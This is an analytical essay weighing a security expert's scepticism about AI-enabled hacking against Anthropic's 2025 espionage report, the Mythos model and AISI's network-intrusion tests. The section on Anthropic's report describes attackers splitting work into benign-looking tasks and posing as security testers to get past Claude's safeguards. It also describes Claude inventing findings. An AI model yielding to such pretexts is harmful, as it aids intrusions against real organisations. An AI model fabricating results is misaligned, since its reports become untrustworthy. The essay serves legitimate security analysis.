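Williams has sometimes had something to sell when commenting publicly. In 2021, for example, his comments to TechCrunch helped launch BreachQuest's software. Two of his main statements on AI-enabled hacking appeared on IANS's website. IANS has less reason than a software vendor to frighten its clients, but those clients do pay it to tell them which threats they can ignore.

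He was already speaking about AI before those statements. His IANS faculty page lists a talk he gave on 19 August and 17 September 2025 about how companies could safely adopt "agentic AI", meaning systems that make decisions and act with little supervision. Two months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how hackers had used Claude as an agent.

### Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers

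Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

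The hackers built a system that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A person picked the target. Claude then surveyed the network, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. It needed a person's approval to start the attack itself and to use stolen passwords to go further into the network. A person also made the final decision on which data to take.

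Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but does not say what the percentage measures. In one of its two examples, Claude ran for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude ran for two to six hours and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter runs had the shorter reviews, humans accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time. Anthropic puts human effort well above that, at 10 to 20 percent, so its estimate probably includes other work, such as choosing targets.

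The hackers relied overwhelmingly on commodity tools, which are widely available attack programs. This concerns Anthropic because if the skill lies in coordinating ordinary tools and an AI can do that, groups with less experience and money could run campaigns of this size. The company also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

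### "A piece of marketing material"

Williams told Diaz Munoz (2025), in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, that he was "very underwhelmed" by Anthropic's report and that it was "a piece of marketing material for Anthropic". The interview page is dated 11 November 2025, which cannot be right because Anthropic published the report on 13 November. The date in the page's web address, 26 January 2026, is more plausible.

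The charge of marketing is partly fair. Anthropic names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other defenders check its account. Its report also ends by presenting Claude as crucial for defence. But Williams exaggerated when he summed up the message as being that people can be protected "only with our AI", since Anthropic advises security teams to try AI in general. Some of the report is also poor advertising, such as the admissions that spies got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude made things up.

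Williams did not dispute the main facts, and he cited Anthropic's statement about commodity tools to support his view that the attacks were nothing new. He and Anthropic drew different conclusions from those facts. Anthropic expects more groups to become capable of large attacks, while Williams stressed that defenders already know these tools and should get very good at stopping them. These views can both be true, because a familiar attack is still a problem when many more people can carry it out.

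### Five times the phishing

Williams predicted that AI would "scale attacks and make them go faster" without inventing new techniques or malware. His example was phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. If AI multiplies phishing attacks by five, a security team has five times as many to handle, even if the messages are no more convincing than before.

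Suppose a company's staff report 100 suspicious messages a day and an analyst needs 12 minutes for each, which makes 20 hours of work. At 500 messages, the work takes 100 hours. The company then needs to hire five times as many analysts, cut the average time to 2.4 minutes, or have software close four out of five cases so that analysts still handle only 100.

Williams expected few teams to get more staff, so he recommended automation, though not necessarily with AI. For known techniques he preferred security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), software that follows a fixed series of steps when it receives a certain kind of alert. It might check the links in a reported message, delete copies from other inboxes and lock an affected account. Fixed steps are predictable, which matters when a mistake could lock out half the company. His preference has since received some support from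 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

The example's weak point is its assumption that the messages do not improve. Williams conceded that phishing might be "a slight exception" to his rule that attacks were not getting better. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. If that held while the number of messages rose fivefold, clicks would rise more than twentyfold. Filters would stop some of the messages, but the team would still face many more break-ins as well as a longer queue of reports.

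The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Williams on attacks in general. In November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. These attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency thought standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said the AI tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier.

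CSIS also concluded that AI was making existing methods faster and cheaper, but it mentioned one exception to Williams's prediction about malware. This was VoidLink, a sophisticated malicious program that AI had largely written. AI had already produced "brand new" malware if the term just means a new program, but VoidLink may not count if it means a program that does something no earlier malware did.

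### Did machines beat humans in 2016?

Williams argued that fear of AI hackers was old, citing the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2016. Computers had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, exploit them in their rivals' copies and repair their own copy while keeping it running. Williams described the contest correctly but wrongly said that the bots had beaten "the best humans in the world".

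DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes a final in which seven teams' machines competed without human players. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. The organisers of DEF CON's own hacking contest then invited it to play against human teams (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, according to the final scores from the organisers, LegitBS (2016). It finished only 1,321 points behind the team above it, and Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that it had been ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. David Brumley was well placed to compare them because he headed ForAllSecure and was the faculty mentor of the human team that won.

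The mistake weakens Williams's argument. He said of the 2016 contest that "the world didn't end then, and it won't now". The quiet decade that followed would be a good reason to stay calm about AI if machines had beaten the best human hackers. But the machine lost, so the decade shows little about what happens once machines are better than most people.

Williams also called the technology "basically AI and machine learning", but Brumley credits two methods of program analysis with finding Mayhem's bugs. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, found 67 percent of the bugs. Symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead a program down each possible path, found the other 33 percent.

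Brumley's article does support the wider distinction between scale and novelty. In an earlier study, Mayhem examined 37,391 programs, found 13,875 new bugs, and produced 250 exploits that gave control of a machine's command line, at $21 each. But it searched only for the kinds of flaw that people had programmed it to find. Humans still had to invent new kinds of attack, such as the timing attack, which uses how long a computer takes to respond to work out a secret.

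### Mythos and the classified networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

US intelligence agencies took part, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not just within weeks, but within hours". On 29 June, IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) reported his statement and pointed out that finding a flaw within hours does not mean exploiting it as quickly. The distinction is fair, but Warner spoke of breaking in, and IANS gives no test results that would show which description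 is right.

Williams called the headline "clickbait". He said classified networks have a "ridiculously low" attack surface, meaning very few points where an attacker could try to get in, "because you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". These networks are separate from the public internet, so a criminal with a powerful AI model cannot simply connect to one and look for flaws.

Separation reduces the number of possible attackers but does not keep them all out. An employee can misuse legitimate access, and an intelligence service can try to get a device into the building. The NSA's COTTONMOUTH plug, which has a radio link, would be useful against a computer with no internet connection. Warner's claim matters a great deal for an attacker who does get in, because isolated systems are often old or custom-built and hard to update, so they may contain many unfixed flaws.

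Williams and Warner were therefore talking about different parts of the risk. Williams argued that few people can reach a classified network, and Warner that a model can do a lot of damage there. Their points would be easy to reconcile if the testers gave Mythos access to the networks at the start, but IANS does not say whether they did.

In the same article, another IANS expert, Adrian Sanabria, made a stronger claim than Williams did. He said that Mythos could not find significant security problems without an expert directing it, and that he had seen no evidence to the contrary. There was already some contrary evidence, including the zero-days that CSIS mentions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, and the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small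 and weakly defended, however, so the test did not show how well the model would do against a more secure one.

### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

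The models had some advantages a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, both models did original security research to find their way through. Sanabria's remark was about Mythos, but the result shows that the need for expert direction is no longer a general limit on AI hacking.

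How much it counts against Williams depends on what "new" means. A model can find a new flaw in a program without inventing a new kind of attack. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its safety rules. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies" against such targets.

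| What the attacker uses | Evidence that AI can do it | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws and commodity tools | Anthropic's 2025 case and the attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 | Install existing fixes and automate the response to familiar alerts |
| New flaws of a known kind | Mythos's zero-days | No fix exists at first, but they can limit access and watch for familiar behaviour after a break-in |
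| A new kind of attack | No clear example among these cases | They may not know what to look for |

Taken literally, Williams's prediction that AI would not invent new techniques has held up so far, though the kind of original research AISI describes makes it less certain. His practical advice has held up less well. He told clients they had to get "really good at defending against commodity malware", but a company that prepares only for known tools is poorly protected against a model that finds its own way in.

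Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also describes tests outside simulated networks, on real software and hardware, where success often depends on finding unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, which had the best-protected targets.

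The AISI test did not contradict Williams's other main points. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so it is unclear whether the fast response he recommends would have stopped the models. A break-in took about five hours, which suggests that a team needs to react within hours and fits his emphasis on speed. The test also did not measure whether a model could get onto an isolated classified network from outside.

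The NCSC was much less relaxed than Williams had been. In its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it called the result "a major step change" and urged organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A month earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are consistent, because AI can become much more dangerous by getting better at familiar kinds of attack.

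Williams does not appear to have publicly revised his view by early December 2026. His June comment on Mythos was as sceptical of the headlines as his interview on Anthropic's report, and he had only had a few days to respond to the AISI test.
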